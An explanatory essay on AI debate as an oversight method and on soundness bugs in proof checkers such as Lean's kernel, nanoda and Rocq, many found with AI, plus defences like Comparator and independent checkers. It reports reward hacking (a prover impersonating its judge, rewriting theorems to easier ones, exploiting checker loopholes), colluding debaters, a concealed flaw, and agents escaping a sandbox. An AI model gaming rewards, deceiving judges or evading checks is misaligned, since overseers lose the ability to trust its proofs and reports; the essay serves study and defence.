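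Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied the use of debate to train an AI. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The reward depended only on the judge's opinion, so the AI could earn it by fooling the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. When the AI worked alone, it soon did this, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a second copy of the AI criticised each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's opinion gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the AI's peak when working alone.

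These results depended on a limit to how much the critic could write. Without one, its criticisms kept getting longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge believed them. Letting the first AI reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

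In another test, they instructed the AI to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and the AI went back to solving the problems. They call this a mild test because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than an aim the AI has learned. They also point out that persuasive but false arguments may be harder to detect outside mathematics.

### Debate and amplification compared with formal proof

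| | Formal proof | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must trust | The checker, its logic, the specification and the world model | The judge, and real competition between the AIs | The way people split questions, and the assistants' answers |
| Which questions they can ask | Those with a formal statement | Those where a dispute can end in something a judge can check | Those that people can split into easier ones |
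| Whether the AI needs special training | No | Yes, to win debates | Yes, to imitate the team |
| What happens as the AI outgrows people | The checker's guarantee stays the same | The judge becomes easier to mislead | People find it harder to notice bad answers |
| What a failure looks like | A rejected output, or a valid proof about a wrong model | A convincing false answer | Errors in small answers that spread to the final one |

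*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees for a person who checks an AI's claims. These guarantees depend on two error rates, which are how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Both rates are zero with a sound proof checker, which no human judge can match.

An even more important difference is that debate is used to train the AI. In the original proposal, developers can skip the debate once training is over and take the AI's first answer, trusting the AI on the theory that debate has made it honest. In doubly-efficient debate, the second AI still looks for errors after training, but no person judges the dispute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four claims that would make this kind of trust reasonable, none of which a formal proof needs: the AI has become good at debate,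 being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and its users can tolerate some errors.

Debate also fails if the AIs stop competing. Two copies of an AI with a hidden aim may care more about that aim than about winning, and then neither will expose the other's lies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which each debater can inspect the other's internal workings and win by showing the judge signs of deception. This gives the debaters a better way to win, but it helps only if they want to win.

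Debate seems to get less reliable as AI gets stronger, though the evidence comes from games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who measured how well weaker AIs could supervise stronger ones in four games, including debate. For a given gap in ability, supervision succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the supervised AI got stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that when the judge is much weaker, the AIs should work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points the judge can verify. This makes the judge's task easier, but it relies more on the AIs. Irving and colleagues had already warned that if both AIs are rewarded for seeming honest, they can agree on the same lie.

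A rejected proof is also a much safer failure than a debate that the honest side loses. If the checker rejects a controller, the owner of the water tank knows about it and loses only the use of that controller. Nobody notices when a judge accepts a false answer, because the debate looks the same as one the honest side won. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an AI for admitting that a question is too hard, if it can defend that claim against its opponent. They consider honest ignorance acceptable but think successful lies could be disastrous.

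### A debate about the water tank

The owner can also combine formal proof with debate. The proof about the water tank assumes that the pump adds at most 2 units per step, which the checker can't confirm. The owner could have two AIs debate this assumption, with Alice arguing that it is true and Bob arguing that the pump sometimes adds more.

1. Alice cites the manufacturer's data sheet, which gives 2 units as the maximum.
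2. Bob says the valve has worn since then, and points to an entry in the log where the level rose by 3 units in one step.
3. Alice says the level sensor was faulty that day.
4. Bob points to a test from the same morning, in which the sensor agreed with a measuring stick.

The judge only has to look at one log entry and one test record, and doesn't need to know how valves wear. If Bob is right, the owner changes the limit in the world model from 2 to 3. The checker then rejects the old controller but accepts one that stops adding water above 7.

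This works only if the records are genuine. Irving and colleagues remark that debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin is never revealed. An engineer has to check in person if an untrusted AI can alter the log, or if nobody has measured the valve in freezing weather.

Alice could also obfuscate by dividing her claim into thousands of combinations of temperature, water pressure and valve age, and saying that the pump obeys the limit in each. Bob may know that valves like this one fail under some conditions without knowing which. Under the original rules, the judge would examine one combination, probably find nothing wrong, and side with Alice. Under the prover-estimator rules, Bob could give each combination a small chance of failure, and Alice would gain very little unless she could show that he was wrong. The owner would then have no assurance about the valve, which is the right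 outcome when neither AI knows where it fails.

When a debate produces the world model, the guarantee about the real tank is only as reliable as the judge. If judges accept too low a limit on the flow in one debate out of ten, the proofs will be valid but some of the tanks may still overflow. A cautious owner could use debates only to raise the assumed limit. If Alice wrongly won a debate, the limit would stay the same and the owner would be no worse off than before. If Bob wrongly won, the limit would rise unnecessarily, and the tank would hold less water than it could until an engineer measured the flow and corrected the figure. Under this rule, the debates would need to be right only often enough to make the measurements worth taking.

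## Errors that AI has found in proof checkers

Relying on a proof checker assumes that it accepts only valid proofs. Users of proof assistants have long known that this assumption can fail. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration in Lean, describes soundness bugs as "rare but not entirely non-existent". Honest users find such bugs only by accident. AI has exposed flaws they missed, both when developers trained models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts and when researchers used AI to attack proof checkers directly.

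To demonstrate a soundness bug, researchers usually get the checker to accept a proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof. Every other statement follows from False by the ordinary rules of logic. In the water tank example, an AI that could prove False could "prove" that any controller is safe, including one that never turns the pump off, without having to get the checker to accept 9 + 2 = 10.

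### Why rewarding accepted proofs exposes flaws

If one proof attempt in a million happens to trigger a flaw in the checker, a person who writes ten proofs a day would trigger one about every 270 years on average.

AI provers in training make attempts much faster. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write proofs in Lean. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in total. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. At that rate, a million attempts take about 122 rounds.

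Training then makes the accident more common. DeepSeek's training algorithm scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem. In its usual form, an attempt with reward r scores (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. A successful attempt scores only about 0.18 if 31 of the 32 attempts succeed, but about 5.6, or 31 times as much, if it is the only success. Training therefore pushes the model hardest towards whatever works on problems where nearly everything else fails, and a flaw that lets any proof through works on all of those problems.

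In an earlier stage of training, DeepSeek also added the proofs that Lean had verified to the model's training examples. If Lean wrongly accepts a proof, the model learns to imitate it along with the valid ones. This can happen without any intent to deceive people.

### False successes in ordinary training

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that at least three of the proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were not proofs. One was a solution from miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems. The other two were the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model's solutions on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

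These proofs used a Lean command that searches the library for a helpful result. When such a proof is unfinished, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder named "sorry" and normally warns the user. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug could suppress the warning, so Lean reported success although no theorem had passed the kernel's normal check. The error was in the surrounding software that tells the user whether a proof has succeeded, not in the kernel.

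In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured how often the smaller model did this on PutnamBench. They listed the axioms behind every proof that Lean accepted. An unfinished proof depends on a special axiom that stands in for the missing part, so the gap is visible in the list even when there is no warning. They discarded 4 successes when the model had 32 attempts at each problem, and 8 when it had 128.

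Vamshi and Yang also tried a tree search, which spends more of its attempts on approaches that have already produced accepted proofs. With the same numbers of attempts, they had to discard 11 and 19 successes. They don't attribute these counts to the search, but one would expect an increase from a method that favours whatever Lean accepts. The model learned nothing during these tests, so selection alone could cause an increase.

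Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, called the DeepSeek case a very subtle example of how people can trick Lean, and gave a much simpler one. An author can redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication. Lean then accepts "1 + 0 = 0", because 1 × 0 is 0. The kernel correctly checks the redefined statement, but a reader will misunderstand it. Lean's official checking tools did not catch the trick.

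In other cases, the flaw was in the scripts that developers used to calculate the reward. *GAR* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter prover that could revise its own work, which it did by simplifying the statements it was supposed to prove. By the fourth training step, it had changed 74% of them at least once. A penalty for such changes kept the figure below 40%. Even if the kernel checks every one of these proofs correctly, the reward will be wrong, because the proof is of an easier theorem. Peano Lab's small checker keeps its own copy of the statement for this reason.

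*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) also reports severe reward hacking during ordinary training, caused by loopholes in the evaluation pipeline. The team repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80. When testing the finished model, they checked separately that it had not tampered with the theorems.

### Attacks on the kernels

In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in proof checkers. The model found seven proofs of False in Rocq and three in independent checkers for Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. However, that kernel was already unsound because of a serious bug that became public in July. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected. This illustrates Kang and Kim's point that a report of "nothing found" doesn't guarantee safety.

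The first of the July bugs to become public was a different one. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. For one kind of definition, the kernel skipped a check that it ran on ordinary definitions and theorems. An attacker could exploit this only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel.

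Lean makes that fairly easy, because a Lean file can contain programs, called metaprograms, that run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use them to automate proofs and add notation. The developers pointed out that a malicious metaprogram already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gave attackers nothing new. For proofs that may be dishonest, they recommend a tool called Comparator, which the bug did not affect. It extracts the proof as plain data and checks it separately from the author's metaprograms.

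On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on another bug. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Testing has never found an exception. Kumar's proof had no "sorry" in it, and Lean accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

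skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of what had happened. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had found the overflow in Lean's runtime a few months before, reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

The flaw was in how the kernel handled inductive types. An inductive type is defined by a list of ways to build something. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the definition refers to itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a node and a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates nested definitions into simpler ones before checking them. Parts of the original could disappear in the translation, so the kernel never checked them, and an attacker could put an ill-formed expression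 there.

Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because the software that runs before the kernel checks those parts and rejects the bad expression. The bug could therefore survive years of honest use. But a metaprogram can bypass that software and send a definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but the old version had an unrelated flaw. It did not verify the name of a type in one kind of expression. The part of Kumar's proof that the official kernel skipped contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had publicly reported the nanoda flaw about a week earlier, and a fix was already available. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that the two flaws were found so close together because models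 strong enough to find them had become available.

A second checker protects well against accidental errors. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a million, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a trillion. Those odds don't apply to an attacker who knows both checkers' flaws and builds a proof to exploit them. Checkers' mistakes can also be related. A third Lean checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code.

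People quickly realized that this particular proof was a cheat, and according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell. Kumar had published it during the launch of a company that uses a rival checker, Candle, which has been formally verified. An AI that wanted a false proof accepted would be unlikely to refute one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, because a claim that some controller is safe would attract much less attention.

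Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as well as in Lean.

The developers then examined the rest of the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists three soundness bugs and a possible fourth, in addition to the two fixed in July. One of the three bugs affected people who used Comparator without also running an external checker such as nanoda.

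### Three more routes to False from OpenAI

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found using the company's internal models. Two of the flaws were in the kernel. The fixes first appeared on 21 August, in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

The first error was in how the kernel stored the results of its equality checks. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. It might therefore confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. Confirming the first two equalities put a and c in the same group, so the check of whether a equals c then succeeded instead of failing.

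The new answer was correct, but the kernel's answer now depended on which questions it had already answered, and other parts of the kernel relied on getting a consistent answer. A specially made input used this inconsistency to create a definition whose type disagreed with its computation rule, and derived False from the disagreement. An OpenAI agent then built two different exploits from the same flaw, both of which Nanoda catches.

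The second flaw was in how Lean's kernel separates proofs from data. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, one proof of "there is a whole number below 10" can give 0 as the example and another can give 1. If people could extract the number from a proof, these equal proofs would have to yield equal numbers, so 0 would equal 1. The kernel prevents this with a rule against extracting data from proofs, which requires it to recognise what counts as a proof. It classified one kind of malformed expression as "not a proof" when it should have rejected the expression altogether, so the rule did not apply.

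Nanoda also accepted the false proof based on this flaw. Kumar's Collatz proof needed two different flaws to get past both checkers, but this proof needed only one. The Lean developers believe that lean4lean does not have this flaw.

All three of OpenAI's routes require deliberately constructed input. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), they therefore matter when people check proofs from an untrusted source, but not when they check only their own code. Proposals for using an untrusted AI concern the first case.

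### Flaws in the runtime and the compiler

OpenAI's third route exploited a bug in Lean's runtime rather than a mistake in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts how many places in a program refer to each object in memory, so that it can free the memory once nothing refers to the object. The count had 32 bits, so it could hold only about 4.3 billion different values. If an attacker created enough references, the count wrapped round and the runtime could free memory that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove False.

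The bug resembles the one in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, where a 64-bit sum in the same runtime overflowed. That bug affected a program that people had proved correct, while this one affected the proof checker itself, because the official kernel also runs on Lean's runtime. Nanoda does not use that runtime, so it was unaffected.

Lean uses an outside library called GMP for arithmetic on large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until the patch release of 21 August, which moved the official releases to version 6.3.0.

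Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a flaw in Lean's compiled code, which the security firm found while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. Lean had two conflicting versions of an operation that extracts part of a text. If a user asked for a small slice at an extremely large position, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. By combining the two results, Trail of Bits could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. From that contradiction it derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, whereas Anthropic's real formal proof is 13 million lines long.

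Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a kernel bug. The false proof used an optional command that makes Lean trust the result of running compiled code, which adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. Lean lists the command as an extra axiom whenever someone asks what the proof depends on. DeepSeek's false proofs leave a similar trace in the list of axioms. The Collatz bug does not, since according to VulnCheck the proof of False that it permits uses no axioms at all. Listing the axioms can therefore show that a proof relies on something outside the kernel, but not that the kernel itself has made a mistake.

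The Lean team had a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported it, and removed the remaining discrepancy between the two versions within five days.

### Deliberate attacks and accidental discoveries

| Case | Where the flaw was | How the false success arose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Software around the kernel | Ordinary training and testing |
| *GAR* | Reward script | Ordinary training |
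| *LongCat-Flash-Prover* | Evaluation pipeline | Ordinary training |
| Stérin's experiment | Rocq and independent Lean checkers | Deliberate attack |
| Hulin's bug | Lean's kernel | Deliberately built input |
| Kumar's Collatz "disproof" | Lean's kernel, and separately nanoda | Deliberately built input |
| OpenAI's first two routes | Lean's kernel, and for the second also nanoda | Deliberately built input |
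| OpenAI's third route | Lean's runtime | Deliberately built input |
| Trail of Bits' Fermat "proof" | Compiled code | Deliberately built input |

The failures known to come from ordinary training were all outside the kernel, probably because a prover in training mostly writes ordinary Lean code, which passes through the surrounding software before it reaches the kernel. The kernel bugs of July and August needed unusual input that a model is unlikely to produce by chance.

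This may not last. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* raises the possibility that OpenAI's models found some of the bugs while trying to earn rewards in training, rather than because somebody asked them to look. The Lean developers attribute the discoveries to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search, but OpenAI's training may have played a part.

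The post also warns that if developers reward a model for proofs that get past both the kernel and the AI systems monitoring it, they may end up with a model that is good at deceiving people too. A flawed checker would then not only let through a few false proofs but also help produce the kind of AI it was meant to protect people from.

Nobody can tell from public reports how often this has already happened. Hulin, Gopinathan, Selsam and Trail of Bits all told the developers about the flaws they found, and Kumar published a proof that nobody was likely to believe. The developers fixed most of the flaws within hours or days. An AI trying to exploit such a flaw would have no reason to report it, so the flaw would remain until somebody else found it.

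## Whether proof checkers can be made strong enough

After fixing a flaw in a proof checker, people still don't know how many are left. Those who check an untrusted AI's proofs therefore want defences that work even when the kernel has an unknown flaw. They can keep the AI's code away from the checker, run several checkers on the same proof, move to a simpler logic, or prove that a checker is correct.

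### Comparator

The Lean FRO, the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean, built Comparator to judge AI-written proofs in mathematics competitions. The recipient writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The untrusted author sends a solution file with the same theorem and a complete proof. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

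1. Comparator builds the two files separately. Each build runs in a sandbox that can read the computer's files but can write to almost nothing outside the project's build folder.
2. It exports each result as a plain list of definitions and proofs, with no code to run.
3. It checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both lists.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms the recipient has permitted.
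5. It runs the solution's list through Lean's kernel, and also through nanoda if the recipient asks for that.

Several known tricks fail at one of these steps. If the author redefines the plus sign to make "1 + 0 = 0" true, the solution no longer matches the challenge. A malicious metaprogram can corrupt Lean's memory during the build, but only the exported list goes on to the kernel. The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem by Trail of Bits needs a fourth axiom, so a recipient who permits only Lean's three standard axioms will reject it.

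But Comparator alone would not have stopped Kumar's Collatz "disproof". According to The Lean Language Reference, an attacker could exploit the flaw behind it, and one other fixed by 10 August, through the exported list itself. Isolation doesn't help in such cases, so the recipient needs a different checker. When Lean (2026) released the fix for the Collatz bug, it advised anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

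Comparator's guarantee also requires that users have not compiled the solution beforehand, because the AI's code could have altered the challenge file while it ran. Users must also trust everything the challenge file imports. And the sandbox must contain the AI's code, which is a strong assumption after OpenAI's agents escaped from a tested environment in July. The documentation already includes a workaround for one hole in the sandboxing program. A cautious recipient can build the solution on a separate computer and copy over only the finished files, which Comparator exports without rebuilding them.

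Comparator gives much weaker protection when the recipient leaves part of the statement open. Suppose someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true leaves a blank for the answer and asks for a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. They expect "true" or "false", but the AI can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis and prove that it is equivalent to itself, which passes every check. The developers therefore say that a person or some other verifier must look at any answer of this kind.

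### Running several checkers on the same proof

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wants many independent kernels to check proofs. In June, slides from Lean (2026) argued that when two kernels disagree about a proof, they expose bugs that neither would have caught alone. In July, the Collatz "disproof" got past two checkers, but de Moura's post-mortem, which skybrian quotes, still concludes that checking with an independent kernel works, because the attack needed a separate bug in each checker.

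Anyone can write a kernel and enter it in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers that opened in January 2026. In late November the Arena had 36 entries, in languages that include Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. Lean runs each one on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel gets all of these right. Of the 36 entries, 27 accept none of the invalid proofs, though some of these decline to judge a few.

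The other nine entries wrongly accept between one and six invalid proofs each, 29 acceptances in total. Six of the nine fail the same test, which concerns nested inductive types. Unrelated mistakes would be spread more thinly over the 97 tests, at about one for every three tests. Judging by their names, some of the six are closely related, so the mistake may come from shared code. The Arena also counts two builds of the same code as separate entries, so its 36 entries amount to fewer than 36 independent checks.

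Tests like these are good at finding mistakes somebody has already thought of. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains why they are less good at finding soundness bugs, which are rare and usually occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. The Arena had been running for six months when Kumar published the Collatz "disproof".

Another 30 tests have no expected answer, because Lean's logic has no complete written definition apart from what the official kernel accepts. On some odd inputs, nobody can say what a correct checker should do. The fastest entry, nano-lean, accepts several of these inputs that the official kernel rejects. In a discussion from the Arena's launch, Breitner expected more cases where it would be unclear whether the official kernel's behaviour was a rule or just a programmer's choice (Breitner, Henson and Bailey, 2026). These cases weaken the argument from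 disagreement a little, because two kernels can disagree without either having a bug.

### How much each extra checker helps

Let q be the probability that an AI can find an exploitable flaw in any one checker. Assume that the flaws are unrelated and that the AI can exploit all of them in a single proof, as Kumar's did with two. Then n checkers all fail with probability qⁿ. But the checkers may also have a flaw in common. If an exploitable shared flaw exists with probability c, the total risk is

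c + (1 − c)qⁿ

However many checkers people add, the risk can't fall below c. The table uses invented figures, with q = 10% and c = 2%.

| Number of checkers | Risk if no flaw is shared | Risk with a 2% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2% |

With these figures, the second checker cuts the risk by three quarters. The third removes less than one percentage point, and the next seven together remove about a tenth of a point. Someone with three checkers would do better to make them less alike than to add a fourth.

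Both kinds of failure happened in the summer of 2026. Kumar's proof combined two unrelated flaws, which is the kind of failure the qⁿ part of the formula describes. The official kernel and nanoda shared one of Selsam's flaws, which is the kind the c part describes. Lean4lean shared the official kernel's flaw in Kumar's case but, according to The Lean Language Reference, probably not in Selsam's.

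A recipient who ran current versions of all three checkers would probably have caught both false proofs. If their copy of nanoda had been a week old, the Collatz "disproof" might have got past all three. People who rely on several checkers therefore have to keep updating them, which gives an attacker another way to attack. An AI that could tamper with the place where people download nanoda could get a false proof past it even if nanoda itself had no flaw.

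The value of q also depends on the AI. If an AI could find a flaw in any given checker nine times out of ten, three checkers would all fail 73% of the time even if their flaws were independent, and getting the risk below 10% would take 22 such checkers. Developers can lower q by using the same AI to look for flaws first, as OpenAI did. This works only while developers have access to models as strong as the attacker's.

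### Putting less in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, thinks Lean's kernel does too much, and he questions its design in a July post on Machine Logic. The kernel handles inductive types, including nested ones, and evaluates recursive functions. To do this safely, it has to generate the rules for each new type and check that definitions make sense. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, does almost none of this and is about 500 lines long. Users have to construct recursive functions outside the kernel, by proving theorems about simpler objects. If the code that automates this has a bug, the construction fails, but the bug doesn't produce a false theorem.

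Paulson connects the size of Lean's kernel with the decision to keep proofs as objects. A system that stores every proof must keep them from becoming enormous. One way is to let the kernel do long calculations itself so that the proofs don't have to spell them out, but then the kernel needs code for calculating, which makes it larger. Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, argues that Milner's LCF design, which keeps only the theorems, made stored proofs unnecessary long ago, and calls it "nuts" to use tens of megabytes for proof objects that denote nothing.

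The bugs of 2026 are good evidence for Paulson's argument. The Collatz flaw was in how nested inductive types were handled, and one of OpenAI's exploits built a faulty rule for calculating with an inductive type. HOL Light's design would put both pieces of machinery outside the kernel.

But an untrusted AI changes what people need from a proof assistant. An LCF system leaves the recipient no proof to give to a second checker. The AI's submission is also a program that calls the kernel, so the recipient has to run the AI's code next to the kernel and rely on the programming language to keep them apart. Comparator was designed to avoid this. Paulson says the language's barriers make cheating impossible, which is true if the language works as designed. The flaws in Lean's runtime show that the code underneath a proof assistant can fail too.

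Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models, a newer checker, combines some of the advantages. It starts from the same exported proof file, translates Lean's inductive types into simpler constructions and checks the result in a simpler theory. The developers say it catches both exploits an OpenAI agent built from the first of Selsam's flaws. In the Arena, it correctly judges all 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in 36 minutes, compared with 34 for the official kernel. The developers have also added checks to the official kernel. Since September, it has verified the rules it generates for each inductive type, which makes the kernel safer but its code longer.

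Metamath goes further in the direction Paulson recommends, without giving up stored proofs. Its rules do little more than substitute one string of symbols into another, so its checkers can be very short. In *Mathematics in the Computer* (2021), Mario Carneiro mentions having proved 37 theorems in Metamath from a well-known list of 100, so such a simple system can support serious mathematics. Carneiro also created Metamath Zero, which keeps the statements people need to read in a separate file from the proofs and is meant to have a checker that is proved correct down to its machine code. Proofs in a small logic have to spell out more, but that may not be a problem for an AI that writes millions of lines. Switching from Lean is harder, because most AI provers learned from Lean's libraries, and a specification that depends on Mathlib can't be used elsewhere until somebody translates it.

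### Checkers with a proof of correctness

A proof checker is a program, so people can try to prove it correct. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) proves that parts of a Lean kernel written in Lean are correct. Carneiro reports that the work has uncovered one soundness bug, which the developers then fixed.

Nested inductive types are among the last parts that the proof does not yet cover. The flaw that lean4lean inherited from the official kernel was in its handling of these types, so the proof did not cover the flawed code, as in lean-zip. Because lean4lean is written in Lean, it also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. *Lean4Lean* acknowledges that there are reasons to write a truly independent checker in another language.

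A complete proof about a checker would need to show that the program follows the rules of the logic and that those rules never lead to a contradiction. Carneiro had already shown that the rules of the previous version of Lean are consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent when certain very large infinite sets are added. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency without outside assumptions. The MetaRocq project, which has verified a checker for much of Rocq's logic, also has to assume that calculations in the logic always end, which Rocq can't prove about itself.

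Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, is further along. It is a version of HOL Light whose correctness proof extends to the machine code, so its users don't have to trust a compiler. HOL Light's small logic helps, because its kernel of a few hundred lines is far easier to verify than Lean's.

Another proof assistant checked the proof that Candle is correct, and that assistant could also have a flaw. This is less serious than it may seem, because the researchers were trying to get Candle right and a flaw would do harm only if they had run into it by accident. An AI that submits a false proof to Candle today can't go back and change the proof about Candle. Users still have to trust the hardware and the definitions of "correct". For example, a proof about machine code assumes that reading one row of memory doesn't change bits in another, but an attack called Rowhammer changes bits by reading neighbouring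 rows over and over.

### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, two people who work with formal methods bet $256 on whether AI will soon get a false proof past both Comparator and human experts. Max, who has about eight years of experience in the field, says it will. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, says it won't. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year:

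- Somebody publishes an AI-written Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it and discussing it on Lean's public forum.
- The proof is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because its statement is subtly wrong.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to find the flaw.

They agree that more soundness bugs will turn up and that some AI will cheat. Max argues that companies have a strong financial reason to train models on Lean proofs, that this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat, and that the cheats are getting better. People also find it hard to spot deliberate tricks in code. Max thinks an innocent-looking proof step could even corrupt the computer's memory as a side effect, as in a Rowhammer attack.

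Thomas bets on the investigation, because Lean lets experts inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel usually looks wrong when inspected another way. For example, if you write the malformed definition from the Collatz "disproof" back out as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it. Somebody could automate this test for every definition in a proof. Tricks that rely on metaprograms also have to call unusual functions, which a text search can often find. Experts can examine Comparator's exported list without risk, since it contains no code to run. Thomas worries most about a trick buried in a huge proof, because an AI can easily write 100 million lines. Thomas also admits to having thought less about proofs whose statements are subtly wrong, which count as a win for Max.

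Thomas's reasons are convincing for a famous conjecture, where experts will scrutinize any surprising proof. But a win for Thomas would be little evidence about false proofs of ordinary claims that nobody investigates, such as the claim that a water tank's controller is safe. Automatic probes would help more with these proofs, because the tank's owner could run them on every proof. However, a prover trained against the probes might learn to get past them too.

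### Whether people can keep up with the number of proofs

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that no technical defence will be enough, because AI produces far more proofs than people can read. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticise it and use its ideas. The new paper responds to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. DeMillo and Lipton say Lean had verified 162 of them, and they think the volume guarantees that most flaws will go undetected. They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse". If one false lemma gets into a shared library, any statement can be proved from it, and thousands of later proofs may depend on it before anybody notices.

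DeMillo and Lipton misunderstand what a checker is for when they include the AI's own reasoning among the things a reader has to trust. A sound checker rejects false proofs wherever they come from and however many it checks. They also attribute nanoda's failure on the Collatz "disproof" to blind spots it shared with the official kernel, but de Moura's post-mortem found two unrelated bugs. Their point applies much better to the flaw that nanoda did share with the kernel in August.

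If a checker is unsound, more attempts mean more chances to hit a flaw, but machines can also recheck proofs far faster than people can read them. The fastest checker in the Arena gets through all of Mathlib in 63 seconds of processor time. At that speed, a thousand libraries of the same size would take about 17 and a half hours. The official kernel would need a little over 23 days, which is still practical if many computers share the work. Whenever somebody fixes a flaw in a checker or writes a new one, people can run every stored proof through it, whereas a human referee who discovered a blind spot could hardly reread a lifetime of papers. Rechecking the proofs identifies the lemmas that no longer pass, along with everything that depends on them.

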